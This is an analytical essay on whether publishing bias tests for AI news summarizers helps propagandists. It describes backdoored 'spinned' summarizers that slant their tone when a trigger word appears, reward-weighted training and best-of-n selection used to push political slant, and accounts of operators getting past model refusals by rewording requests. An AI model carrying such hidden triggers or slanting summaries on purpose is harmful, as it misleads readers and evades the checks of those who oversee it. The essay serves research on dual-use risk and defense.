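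A skeptic could test the attacker's claim by running the same program on the unaltered article. If the program always gives the same summary of the same text, a summary that differs from the attacker's would be strong evidence of manipulation. A difference would prove little if the program is a chatbot, because a chatbot's summaries vary from one run to the next.

The first premise is therefore true of the name-swap test, but the slant it offers an attacker is probably slight and hard to aim.

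### Measuring, selecting and training

A bias test that can score how strongly any text slants toward one side can also help produce slanted text. The same score that measures a finished text can be used to select the most slanted of several drafts or as a target in training a model.

Researchers usually want a bias test to measure slant. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models for faithful, centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning summaries of the news and scored them all with a single evaluator. The summaries tended to cluster around the center, and Grok 4's varied the most. A propagandist could use such an evaluator to check whether a text leans far enough or would still pass as neutral, though the evaluator would not change the text itself.

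Selection does change what readers see. The attacker generates *n* drafts and keeps the one with the highest score:

*y*\* = the *y*ᵢ with the largest *s*(*y*ᵢ), for *i* = 1, …, *n*.

The gain from selecting the highest-scoring draft depends on how much the drafts vary. If their scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 drafts will on average score about 1.5σ above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5σ, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2σ. Going from 10 drafts to 1,000 therefore roughly doubles the gain. Selection is also limited to drafts the model produces, and if the score is unreliable, the top draft may be one that the evaluator misjudged. Swap-and-restore with several names is a modest version of selection in which the names supply some of the variety.

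Training is the strongest of these uses because it changes what the model tends to write. The attacker trains the model once and no longer needs to score drafts, because every later draft comes from the shifted model. The slant can also extend to subjects that did not come up in training, and it reaches people who use the model without knowing about the score.

The best current evidence comes from *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026), which had the benign purpose of letting developers adjust one aspect of a model's behavior, such as an unwanted political tilt, without disturbing the rest. The researchers turned the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 criteria for judging an answer, with separate scores for liberal and conservative argument. They raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument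 by the same amount, or the reverse. They then used the weighted score to choose the best of several answers to each question, and trained three open models on those answers.

The models' answers to new questions moved in the chosen direction, including on political topics that the researchers had left out of the training. The Gemma and Qwen models could match or go beyond both ends of the range that Gaebler and colleagues found among existing models. Scores for general knowledge and following instructions stayed broadly stable across the settings, although some trained models did worse than the originals. The models were answering political questions rather than summarizing news, but the approach does not seem specific to questions.

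Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, used a slant score to make a model more balanced. An evaluator placed each answer on a scale from 1, the most left-leaning, to 5, the most right-leaning. The reward for an answer was

reward = (reward for balance) × (reward for helpfulness),

and the reward for balance was highest at 3. Multiplying the two prevents a model from earning a high reward with an evasive answer that says nothing. After training on about 1,000 prompts, the model's score for treating matched left-wing and right-wing topics evenly in tone and framing rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent. The best of the leading models in the comparison scored 47.4 percent.

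If the reward were highest at 2 or 4, the same method should train a model to lean moderately left or right. Phan and colleagues did not try this, but it is a reasonable inference because Gaebler and colleagues moved models in both directions. The balanced version can also slant a model by accident. The evaluator judges balance by comparing each answer with one left-leaning and one right-leaning example, so if one example is more extreme than the other, the model will learn a skewed idea of the middle.

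Some measures of bias can also be used to shift a model's output without retraining. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used posts by members of Congress to locate a representation of partisanship inside a language model. Strengthening or weakening that representation as the model wrote changed its output.

The name-swap test is less adaptable than these scores. Training a model to slant its summaries requires a score with a political direction, which the test does not supply. Rewarding a model for mentioning Biden more often would produce summaries that mention him more, but those mentions could be favorable or unfavorable.

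### Spinned models

In 2021, before people could ask a chatbot for a slanted summary, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained summarizers to produce them. These "spinned" models behaved normally on most articles but gave their summaries a chosen tone when a particular word or name appeared. The training scored tone with an ordinary sentiment classifier made for customer reviews, so even a tool with no connection to politics can be used to train a model to slant its summaries.

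In the main experiment on BBC articles, an unmodified model wrote positive summaries 41.2 percent of the time. The spinned model did so 65.3 percent of the time when the chosen word appeared and 40.3 percent of the time when it did not. The standard quality score, ROUGE-1, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person, so the small drop means that the slanted summaries still resembled normal ones. It does not measure whether they were accurate.

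These results are impressive but not overwhelming. More than a third of the summaries were still not positive, partly because some news is too bleak to summarize both coherently and positively. The chosen word in this experiment was "Bolshevik". In further tests with personal names, the share of positive summaries rose by anywhere from 8.4 points for "David Attenborough" to 28.5 points for "Michael". On a large collection of articles from 38 publishers, the gain was only 2.5 points, and quality fell by 3.7.

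Positive wording is also a crude substitute for political support. One of the spinned summaries reported that a "badass lion" had escaped from a South African national park, a phrase that would not make any politician in the article look better. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test whether readers found such summaries believable or persuasive, but they recommended user studies. They also proposed a way to detect spinned models.

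Swap-and-restore exploits a bias that a program already has, while spinning creates a new one, and the attacker chooses which name it affects and in which direction. The evidence that spinning works is therefore of little use in predicting how well swap-and-restore would work.

### Three kinds of user

How useful each method is to an attacker depends on what the attacker controls. Swap-and-restore requires control of both the article and the summary, because the attacker must change the name in the article and restore it in the summary. An outside propagandist who runs a summarizer controls both, but can also edit the summary by hand or ask a model for a slanted one, so swap-and-restore saves little work.

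A spinned model is not an obvious choice for this person either. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observe that spinning makes sense only if the attacker does not alter the articles, since otherwise it would be simpler to add the spin when the model is used. They do suggest that a propagandist could run a spinned summarizer and post its output on social media. The main advantage would be that the program could process a stream of news without anyone choosing the articles.

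A supplier of models, by contrast, doesn't see the articles that customers will summarize or the summaries they will publish, so it cannot swap and restore anything. A slant inside the model works without that access. The newspaper or website that uses the model may publish slanted summaries in good faith, under a name that its readers trust.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that some of the slant can survive when a customer trains their own summarizer from compromised material. This gives the attacker wider reach but a weaker effect. In three versions of this scenario, the share of positive summaries rose by 3.6, 6.4 and 12.5 points, compared with 24.1 points when the attacker's own model wrote the summaries.

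The company that runs a popular summarizer has the most power to slant summaries, because it controls the article, the model and the summary. It could use any of these methods on every request, but it would have little reason to use swap-and-restore, since it can change the model or its instructions directly. Xia and colleagues point out that browser summarizers are closed systems designed to spare people from reading the full article, so users have little reason or means to notice an inaccuracy.

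The audit gives no evidence that any company deliberately slants its summaries. The browsers mostly made the news calmer, while a propagandist usually wants the opposite. They toned down 56.1 percent of the angry articles and added anger to only 2.3 percent of the others. Even so, a company could create a slant by calming one side's articles more than the other's. Edge treated left-leaning and right-leaning articles unevenly, which shows what such a slant might look like, whatever the cause.

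Companies also have legitimate reasons to score their models for political slant and train them on the results, as Phan and colleagues recommend. An outsider who knew only that a company had used such a score could not tell whether it had corrected a slant or introduced one. The company could also misuse a bias test by publishing only the flattering results. Nghiem and colleagues warn that someone could audit the factual sentences of résumé summaries, which were stable, and ignore the evaluative ones, where most of the variation was. Similarly, a news summarizer that names two politicians equally often could pass a test that counts names while describing one of them more kindly.

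## What counts as dual use, and what researchers say about it

A propagandist who swaps names in an article and a company that uses a published bias score to slant its chatbot are both using research in ways its authors may not have wanted. Whether either is an example of dual use depends on the definition, and definitions differ on what counts as misuse of a bias test.

### Military goods, side effects and malicious reuse

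The older sense of "dual use" comes from arms control. European Union law defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that people can use for both civil and military purposes. Taken literally, this definition covers much ordinary software, since both a newsroom and an army's propaganda unit could use a summarizer. The law uses a list to narrow what it controls. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, an official summary of the rules, exporters need authorization for listed items in categories such as nuclear materials, lasers and avionics. They also need it for unlisted items intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in countries under an arms embargo.

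A test for political bias in summaries has no obvious place on that list. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), which explains the rules to researchers, says that much research escapes the controls because it is basic science or already in the public domain, meaning available without restrictions on passing it on. The legal question is very different from the ethical one, because the free availability that can take software outside export controls is what critics of publishing object to.

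The law also requires exporters to get authorization for surveillance technology that a buyer is likely to use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The controls therefore extend beyond military uses, but they don't cover slanted news.

In *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, Hovy and Spruit (2016) applied the term "dual use" to natural language processing, the field that includes automatic summarization. They were concerned that research could harm people even when the researchers meant well. Analyzing writing style can help trace the origin of a historical text, but it can also expose political dissidents who write anonymously. Programs that decode slang and hidden messages can help a censor. Techniques that detect fake reviews can also generate them, which makes them the closest of these examples to a bias test that also shows how to produce slant.

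*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) objects that Hovy and Spruit's definition leaves out malicious reuse. That reading seems too strict. A censor or a writer of fake reviews acts on purpose, but the researcher did not intend the consequence. Hovy and Spruit also ask researchers to pay more attention to how other people appropriate their technology. The difficulty is that their definition is so broad that it covers both deliberate misuse and honest accidents.

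Kaffee and colleagues define dual use as the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts, such as code, data and models, developed without harmful intent. The definition excludes unintended harms, such as the gender stereotypes that machine translation can reproduce. It also excludes tools whose main use is already harmful, among which they count programs that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. This definition fits Zhou and Tan's worry best, because swap-and-restore is a deliberate reversal of a test they designed for measurement.

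### Definitions that are too broad or too narrow

David Resnik asked for a definition of dual use that was wide enough to cover real dangers but narrow enough to keep control manageable. In *A Note on the Definition of “Dual Use”*, the philosopher Forge (2009) answers that a possible bad use is not enough to make something dual use. People can stab each other with scissors, but scissors become a dual-use item only in certain settings, such as the secure area of an airport.

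Forge thinks that whether something counts as dual use should depend on three things that vary with time and place: the risk that someone will use a finding to design a weapon, the threat (whether some group intends the bad use and how likely it is to succeed), and the values by which people judge a use to be bad. Forge also sees no point in classifying objects so common that nobody can control their supply.

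Forge's definition applies only to weapons, so no summarizer would meet it, but the reasoning is still useful. The search-and-replace function that swap-and-restore depends on is as common as the nails in a homemade bomb, so restricting it would be absurd. A trained model that reliably slants the news would be a stronger candidate if someone wanted to use it and had no easier way to get the same result. Forge also points out that knowledge of how to make a weapon stays known once it is out, unlike a failure to control the supply of an object such as fertilizer, which can be corrected next time.

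In *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, Van Miltenburg (2025) surveyed researchers who work on language generation, deliberately using Hovy and Spruit's broad definition of dual use. The 23 respondents mentioned disinformation, scams and impersonation, but also the energy that models consume, the loss of creative jobs and the neglect of minority languages. One worried that people who rely on AI summaries may lose the ability to evaluate longer or more difficult texts. These may all be real problems, but they call for different precautions, and withholding a method would not address most of them.

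Two respondents doubted the point of the question. One did not see what was specific to language generation, since people can use any technology maliciously. The other called the question ridiculous and compared it to asking about the negative effects of matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. In reply, van Miltenburg argues that society pays academics to acquire and share knowledge, so they should consider how their work affects it. This is a fair answer to indifference, but the respondents' objection still applies to any definition based on the mere possibility of misuse. It is much weaker against Forge's approach, which depends on how likely the misuse is.

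Calling something dual use does not settle what to do about it. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026), a commentary on bioethics, warns against using the term to accuse researchers of recklessness, because this discourages them from discussing risks. It also warns against using the label as a shortcut to broad restrictions, and recommends responses proportionate to the risk.

### Propagandists, owners, governments and careless readers

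The definitions give different results when people use a bias test in ways that its authors did not want:

| Case | EU export rules | Hovy and Spruit | Kaffee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A propagandist uses swap-and-restore | Normally outside the controls | Dual use | Dual use, if the summary harms people |
| An owner tunes a chatbot's politics against a published score | Normally outside the controls | Dual use, if it harms people | Dual use only if the owner is malicious |
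| A government demands changes on the strength of a score | Normally outside the controls | Dual use, if it harms people | Unclear, because penalties from those in power may not count as harm |
| A reader honestly misunderstands a finding | Outside the controls | Dual use, if it harms people | Not dual use |

The propagandist is the easiest case to classify. The only doubt is whether a slanted but true summary harms "any, and particularly marginalised groups", as Kaffee and colleagues require. Politicians are hardly marginalized, but "any" could include them and the voters whom the summary misleads.

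A chatbot's owner is harder to judge. An owner who uses Gaebler and colleagues' scores to adjust the chatbot's political tilt is using them as intended. Using a test designed only for auditing to make that adjustment departs from the test's purpose, but the owner may sincerely believe that the chatbot was biased and that the change corrects it. Whether the owner is open about the change may be a better guide than its political direction. A company deceives people if it tilts a chatbot and calls it neutral, but not if it advertises the chatbot as conservative or progressive.

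A well-known example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In June 2025, Musk complained that Grok was repeating the views of the established media. In early July, xAI added a line to Grok's standing instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler on X. The company removed the line and apologized, blaming a faulty update that had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. Musk and his supporters presented the wider effort as a search for truth and a correction of media bias, while critics thought he was changing a widely used product to suit his own politics. The case is good evidence that owners change their chatbots' politics, but it is poor evidence that bias research helps them do it, because Musk's public complaints concerned particular answers rather than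 a score from a published bias test.

The definition of dual use in *Thorny Roses* might not cover some misuse by governments. Kaffee and colleagues include violence but not sanction, which they describe as violence that those in power regard as justified, such as a penalty for breaking rules about technology. If a government fined a company because its chatbot scored as too left-wing or too right-wing, the fine would be a sanction, so the definition might not apply even if the fine were a pretext for silencing opponents. This is hard to reconcile with their own checklist, which asks about surveillance by governments. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, an article about Latin America, uses a broader definition of misuse that includes any unethical or malicious application, and it lists governments and political groups among those who might be responsible.

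The US government made a demand of this kind in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favor. The administration argues that the government should not pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology, and that the order does not regulate the private market. Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that it pressures companies to fit their models to the administration's views. The order names no bias test, so this is also not a case of a government acting on a published score.

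Someone will still have to decide what counts as neutral, and published scores are an obvious resource, but they could support very different demands. Huang and colleagues found that Llama models best preserved the political proportions of the source articles and the tone toward people and organizations. Gemma models did best at covering the people and organizations in the sources and using neutral sentences. No family of models did well on all five measures, so an official who wanted to criticize a company could usually find a measure on which its model did badly, and the company could reply with one on which it did well.

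A careless reader might wrongly conclude, without intending any misuse, that the extra mentions of Biden show the summarizers favored him. If this reader then distrusts accurate summaries, the harm is an unintended consequence in Hovy and Spruit's sense and falls outside the narrower definition. An activist who knows better but spreads the same misreading to discredit a company would fall within that definition. The distinction matters because an author can prevent many honest misreadings by stating clearly how large an effect is and what it does not show, but this would do little to stop the activist.

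### A survey of language researchers

Kaffee and colleagues ran an anonymous online survey from April to June 2022 to find out what people in the field thought about misuse. They advertised it on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists. Of the 256 participants, 48 gave complete responses. The researchers discarded the others, most of whom had answered little beyond the opening questions about themselves. Among the 48, 62.5 percent worked in academia, and doctoral students were the largest group.

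Although 77 percent of respondents called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, only 46 percent thought about it often or always. The largest share, 31.8 percent, took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. The most common precaution, reported by 22.7 percent, was to choose tasks that seemed unlikely to lead to harm, but respondents did not explain how they recognized such tasks. Only 37.5 percent felt positive about their institutions' support.

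Respondents often listed intentional manipulation, including disinformation and attempts to polarize people, among the harms that could come from their own tasks. They also rated each task's vulnerability to misuse from 1 to 5. Work on ethics averaged 4.1, text generation 3.8, and work on resources and evaluation 3.1. A test for political bias could belong to either ethics or evaluation, so the ratings give no clear estimate for it. One danger respondents linked to ethics research was "ethics washing", the use of ethical work to make a product or company look more responsible than it is, for instance by publishing only flattering bias scores.

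Even if the 48 respondents were a random sample, the 46 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The 31.8 percent figure cannot be a share of all 48, because no whole number of respondents gives that percentage. It matches 14 out of 44, so a few respondents probably skipped the question.

The respondents were not a random sample either. Kaffee and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in misuse were more likely to finish the survey, which probably makes the field look more concerned than it is. Some opponents did respond, including one who wrote "Please don't ruin science." Nearly all the respondents were in Europe or North America, with three in Asia and one in Africa. The survey also closed several months before ChatGPT was released and made fluent machine-written text available to almost anyone. Researchers may be more worried now, so it would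 be wrong to treat these percentages as current opinion.

The gap between concern and action is still believable, but it need not mean the respondents were careless. A researcher may consider dual use important and also judge, correctly, that nobody would bother to misuse a particular dataset. The survey did not establish how many of those who took no precautions had reason to take them.

### The checklist and its question about disinformation

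Kaffee and colleagues used the responses to write a checklist of eight yes-or-no questions, which they hoped conferences would add to their existing forms. Five concern the work itself:

- whether the authors have stated its intended use
- whether companies or governments could use it for surveillance
- whether it has a military application
- whether anyone could use it to harm or oppress people, particularly marginalized groups
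- whether anyone could use it to manipulate people intentionally, for example by spreading disinformation or polarizing them

The other three concern prevention, namely whether the authors used available resources to limit misuse, whether they received relevant ethics training, and whether an ethics board reviewed and approved the work with dual use in mind.

For the name-swap test, the answer to the question about disinformation is yes, as Zhou and Tan in effect say in their ethics statement. The question suits their case well because it covers manipulation in general, with disinformation as an example, and so includes summaries that are slanted but true. Its weakness is that it is only about whether manipulation is possible, so an honest author would have to answer yes for a word processor, a translation program or almost any language model.

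Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, make a similar criticism on behalf of researchers who study attacks on language models and defenses against them. They write that the answer to the questions about military use, oppression and manipulation will typically be yes in that field, so the checklist does not help researchers deal with misuse. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, the checklist cannot be used to tell dangerous work from harmless work. Forge's reasoning suggests that it would also be useful to ask who would want to misuse the method and whether they already have something better.

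Kaffee and colleagues call their checklist a starting point for discussion, and they did not design it to decide what researchers may publish. They kept it short so that people would use it. A bare yes on the checklist could be useful if it led authors to explain themselves.

The question about ethics boards is less likely to be useful for work on news summaries. Hovy and Spruit explain that these boards mostly review experiments that directly involve human subjects, and that research on existing collections of text rarely needs their approval. A study that runs news articles through a summarizer could therefore raise a political concern without prompting a board to review it.

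Researchers also disagree somewhat about when to consider misuse. Lent and colleagues want them to do so from the planning stage onward, so that ethics does not become an afterthought. Kaffee and colleagues agree that early consideration is important, but they aimed the checklist at the later stages because potential harms are often clearer once the work exists. The name-swap test supports the second view, because nobody could know whether restoring a name would produce a slanted summary until the experiment had shown that the summarizers treated the names differently.

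### What ethics statements say in practice

Many NLP papers include an ethics statement, but few of the statements in one large collection resemble Zhou and Tan's. In *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) searched papers from the field's main archive and extracted 480 statements from 3,357 articles published in 2022 and 1,100 from 4,691 published in 2023. By these figures, the share of articles with a statement rose from 14 to 23 percent, although the search could find only sections with a recognizable title.

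Most of the statements were disclaimers. Authors typically wrote that their work raised no ethical concerns, that they had fairly paid the people who labeled their data, or that they followed the profession's code of ethics. More than a third identified no ethical issue. The most frequent concerns in the rest included misuse, misinformation, bias and privacy. Misinformation came up more often in 2023 than in 2022. Many authors softened their concerns with words such as "potential" and "possible".

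A disclaimer is not necessarily evasive, since many papers pose little danger. But the security papers that Lent and colleagues examined should have more reason to discuss risks, because many of them describe attacks. Of 80 such papers from 2019 to 2024, 41 did not discuss ethics. Only 37 percent mentioned misuse, and none discussed dual use, which the researchers counted separately. The absence of dual use is partly due to terminology, because Kaffee and colleagues' definition includes malicious misuse of well-meant research, so much of the 37 percent would count.

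The papers that proposed defenses are the most relevant to bias detection. Some of their authors thought a defense was unlikely or even impossible to misuse. Others recognized that an attacker could study a defense to get around it. A bias detector has the same weakness, because anyone who can run it can learn what it misses.

In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained programs to recognize biased sentences in American news and examined whether the programs' explanations matched the words that experts had marked as biased. Under the heading "Dual-use risk" in their ethics section, they warn that someone could use automated detection to write biased content that is harder to detect. They say they intend their methods to support transparency. They do not estimate how likely the misuse is or suggest a safeguard against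 it.

Their results suggest that a writer might need to change very little to get past a detector, since the experts marked an average of only 1.72 word units in each biased sentence. The explanations would be a poor guide to what to change, because they matched the experts' choices only slightly better than chance in most tests, and sometimes worse than chance. But the writer would not need them, and could reword a sentence until it passed the best detector, which scored 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Removing a loaded word would also remove some of the bias, but it would leave the slant that comes from the selection of facts, which a program that judges one sentence at a time cannot detect.

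The same section describes a separate danger, that people who use bias detectors without understandable explanations may unjustifiably censor or suppress articles. Such suppression could be an honest mistake, which Kaffee and colleagues would not call dual use, but it may be at least as serious as the risk that Chen and colleagues do call dual use. An official or a platform with a detector can affect many articles at once, including ones the detector has mislabeled.

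Huang and colleagues do not discuss misuse in their ethics statement, although they released code for building their dataset and calculating their measures. They focus on the benefits of fairer summaries, the use of public data and the value of open research. They also caution that measuring bias involves subjective judgment and that their measures are one approach among many. This is sensible advice for readers or officials who might treat a score as conclusive, but it does not address people who want to use the measures to produce slanted summaries.

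That omission may be harmless. The measures rely on political and sentiment classifiers that were already public, so the release probably gave propagandists little that was new. But readers cannot tell whether the researchers considered the risk and dismissed it or never thought of it. Zhou and Tan avoid that uncertainty with a more specific statement, but they also spell out the procedure for anyone who wants to try it.

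## Does publication give propagandists anything they lack?

The second premise of the case against publishing is that publication makes propagandists more capable. That depends as much on what they can already do as on the method.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that determine whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders, and tentatively concludes that it often does. It was written after OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 over concerns about misuse. Only the factors on the attacker's side bear on whether publication gives propagandists something they lack.

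### What attackers could find out for themselves

The most important factor is counterfactual possession, which means that attackers would have had the knowledge even without publication, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Few propagandists would probably know the name-swap trick without publication, because exploiting a program's hidden response to a politician's name is not an obvious way to slant the news. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that many people can recreate a published result, while very few outside the research community may be able to come up with the original idea.

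But an attacker doesn't need this idea if another one works as well. When Shevlane and Dafoe consider what defenders would have found without a publication, they also count "a similarly good" insight, and it makes sense to do the same for attackers.

The remaining factors concern an attacker's ability to absorb and apply the research. One is whether potential attackers will read and understand it. Zhou and Tan describe swap-and-restore in a single sentence, so it is easy to understand, but probably few propagandists read conference papers about summarization.

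Another consideration is sufficiency, or whether the publication contains everything the attacker needs. By this standard the name-swap test is more worrying than most research, because a person with a text editor and a free summarizer can carry it out. It is less sufficient for a whole campaign, because someone still has to find readers and correct the errors that the swap introduces, such as a wrong vice president.

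Transferability is how easily people can turn defensive knowledge into an attack. For example, an attacker who knows how a detection system works may be able to avoid it. The name-swap test transfers easily, but an attacker can use it only to exploit bias that the program already has.

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication helps most in a middle range of skill, which they call the "Goldilocks zone." People below it cannot apply the research, and people above it would have made the discovery anyway. A simple formula expresses the idea:

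chance that publication makes the difference = *a* × (1 − *b*),

where *a* is the probability that a person can apply the research, and *b* is the probability that this person would otherwise have had it or something as good. With invented numbers, a novice with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0 has a 10 percent chance of benefiting. For a competent programmer with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1, the chance is 72 percent. For a leading expert with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.95, it is 5 percent.

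The zone extends further down when research is easy to apply, as with ready-made code for breaking into computers, and further up when only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery. The name-swap test is so easy to apply that *a* is high for almost anyone who can run a summarizer, so the effect of publication depends mainly on *b*. If *a* is 0.9 but 95 percent of these people have an equally good alternative, publication makes a difference for only 4.5 percent of them.

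A scientific insight is most useful to experts who could almost have reached it themselves. Code is most useful to less skilled users, and a trained model to people who cannot afford to train one. Zhou and Tan published an insight and code but no new model, since they tested models that were already public. Their code compares summaries of many thousands of articles, so it would probably save a propagandist little work.

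### Asking for a slanted summary

The obvious alternative to swap-and-restore is to ask a chatbot for a slanted summary. Kennedy and colleagues show how well this works. They gave nine models 1,000 news articles, divided equally among left, center and right, and asked for summaries of about 100 tokens (word fragments) with a specified slant. Each request included three examples of what left, center and right framing look like. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then labeled every summary as left, center or right. These are the results for six of the models:

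| Model | Judged left when asked for left | Judged right when asked for right |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 6.8% |

In most failures, the judge placed the summary in the center. Models seldom produced the opposite slant, so a failed request would usually waste a propagandist's time without hurting the cause. At these rates, GPT-5 would produce a right-leaning summary for about three of every five articles. Someone using Qwen 3, a small model that can run on a private computer, would need about 15 articles for each right-leaning summary, but a script could process them with little effort.

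These percentages depend on a single AI judge, Gemini, which was also one of the nine models and so labeled its own summaries. In a separate test on 12,000 news articles, its labels agreed only modestly with those of the media-rating site AllSides, at about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The commercial models all tended to overuse the center label, and if Gemini also did so with the summaries, it missed some that were slanted. But a third of the articles were already left-leaning, so some summaries might have leaned left without any instruction. Kennedy and colleagues did not have people rate the summaries, and a label of "left" or "right" does not show that a summary was accurate or would persuade anyone.

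Newer models vary in how readily they take a side. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models before the Swedish election of September 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay or a blog post, and phrased each request neutrally, positively and negatively, for a total of 24,717 requests per model. ChatGPT produced neutral or ambivalent text more often than the others. No model clearly favored one side overall, and the stance of the text depended on the issue and the task. They also note that a model may refuse to write a persuasive social media post but write a policy memo on the same issue. The tasks were in Swedish and did not involve summarizing news, so the results are not directly comparable with those of Kennedy and colleagues,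 but they suggest that a propagandist who finds an answer too balanced could try another model or kind of text.

If a model writes one-sided text on request, a propagandist can use an ordinary sentence to specify the target, direction and strength of the slant. Swap-and-restore does not offer that control. A model that writes such text is not necessarily defective, since students, campaigners and speechwriters have good reasons to ask for one side of an argument.

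The disadvantage of the easier route is that the company running the chatbot can see the request. Anthropic prohibits the use of Claude for deceptive political campaigns and enforces the rule with automated classifiers and a team of investigators. A request to summarize an article with one name changed looks innocent. Swap-and-restore could therefore help someone avoid detection, which may be the best argument that it provides any uplift.

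Publication probably gives propagandists only a small advantage. Investigators also look for behavior that innocent-looking requests would not hide, such as many linked websites publishing the same story. Propagandists have also already reworded refused requests and used models that no company monitors.

### DCWeekly and its successors

Researchers foresaw this use of AI before chatbots were widely available. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, the 2021 CSET report that Zhou and Tan cite, Buchanan and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on several disinformation tasks. With little human supervision, the model did reasonably well at rewriting news articles to fit a different worldview.

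Two years later, a propaganda outlet was doing this routinely. DCWeekly, a website that belonged to a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Until September 20, it copied articles word for word, mostly from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site. The operators were already using search-and-replace, though only to disguise where an article came from, by sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with their own.

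From September 20, the site published AI rewrites of articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators' instructions are partly known because the model sometimes repeated them in notes left in the published articles. In one note, the model wrote that the article "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light." Another notice named GPT-3 as the model. Zhou and Tan had published their study four months before the switch, but the operators simply described the slant they wanted, and nothing in these notes suggests that they used the study.

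Judging by the notes, swap-and-restore also looks like a poor fit for such a campaign. The method requires proofreading, and operators who leave a model's remarks to its user in published text are not proofreading carefully.

After DCWeekly adopted AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues used the busier part of the earlier period as their baseline, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch and including them would have exaggerated the increase. The articles also covered a wider range of subjects. The average entropy of their topics, a measure of how evenly an article is spread over different subjects, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Guns and crime became more prominent, even after the researchers adjusted for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. They could not rule out that something else had changed at the site at the same time, or that the new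 mix of topics was accidental.

To find out whether quality had suffered, they surveyed 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Articles from both periods increased agreement with their main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the website about equally credible either way. AI did not make individual articles more effective, but it seems to have given the operators more text and more choice of sources without clearly reducing quality.

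The rewritten articles were probably secondary. They made the site look like a real newspaper so that it could also publish invented stories, such as the claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story. Because the story was invented, a method for slanting summaries of real articles would not have produced it.

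After the BBC exposed DCWeekly in December 2023, similar sites soon appeared, part of a network that the security company Recorded Future calls CopyCop. By May 2024, CopyCop was publishing more than 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts the output of Russia's Internet Research Agency at almost 1,000 items a week at its height around the 2016 US election, with a staff of 400. The comparison is rough, because the agency also created memes and fake personas, while CopyCop mostly rewrote other people's news. Still, general-purpose language models have clearly reduced the need for labor.

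### Campaigns in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the closest recent parallel to a deliberately slanted summary. A French advertising agency used Claude to supply about 70 fake news websites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency rewrote the same real news story in opposite political directions for different audiences, and added political angles to stories that had none. Its politics apparently depended on who was paying. A standard set of instructions was enough to produce the kind of slanting that someone might fear from a reversible bias test.

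Anthropic also describes propagandists who created their own political scores. A Russian-speaking operator at a radio station in the Central African Republic used Claude to write criteria for judging the staff's articles, scored the articles, and asked which employees to dismiss. When Claude objected to the political weighting, the operator gave the weighting a neutral name and continued. DCWeekly's operators also used AI to score source articles, although the surviving explanations of those scores concern a story's importance rather than its slant. Propagandists who want a rough political score can evidently ask a chatbot to make one.

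Refusals and bans do hinder propagandists. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later reports suggested the campaign had gone ahead without it. The wider operation had at least hundreds of staff and ran AI models on its own equipment.

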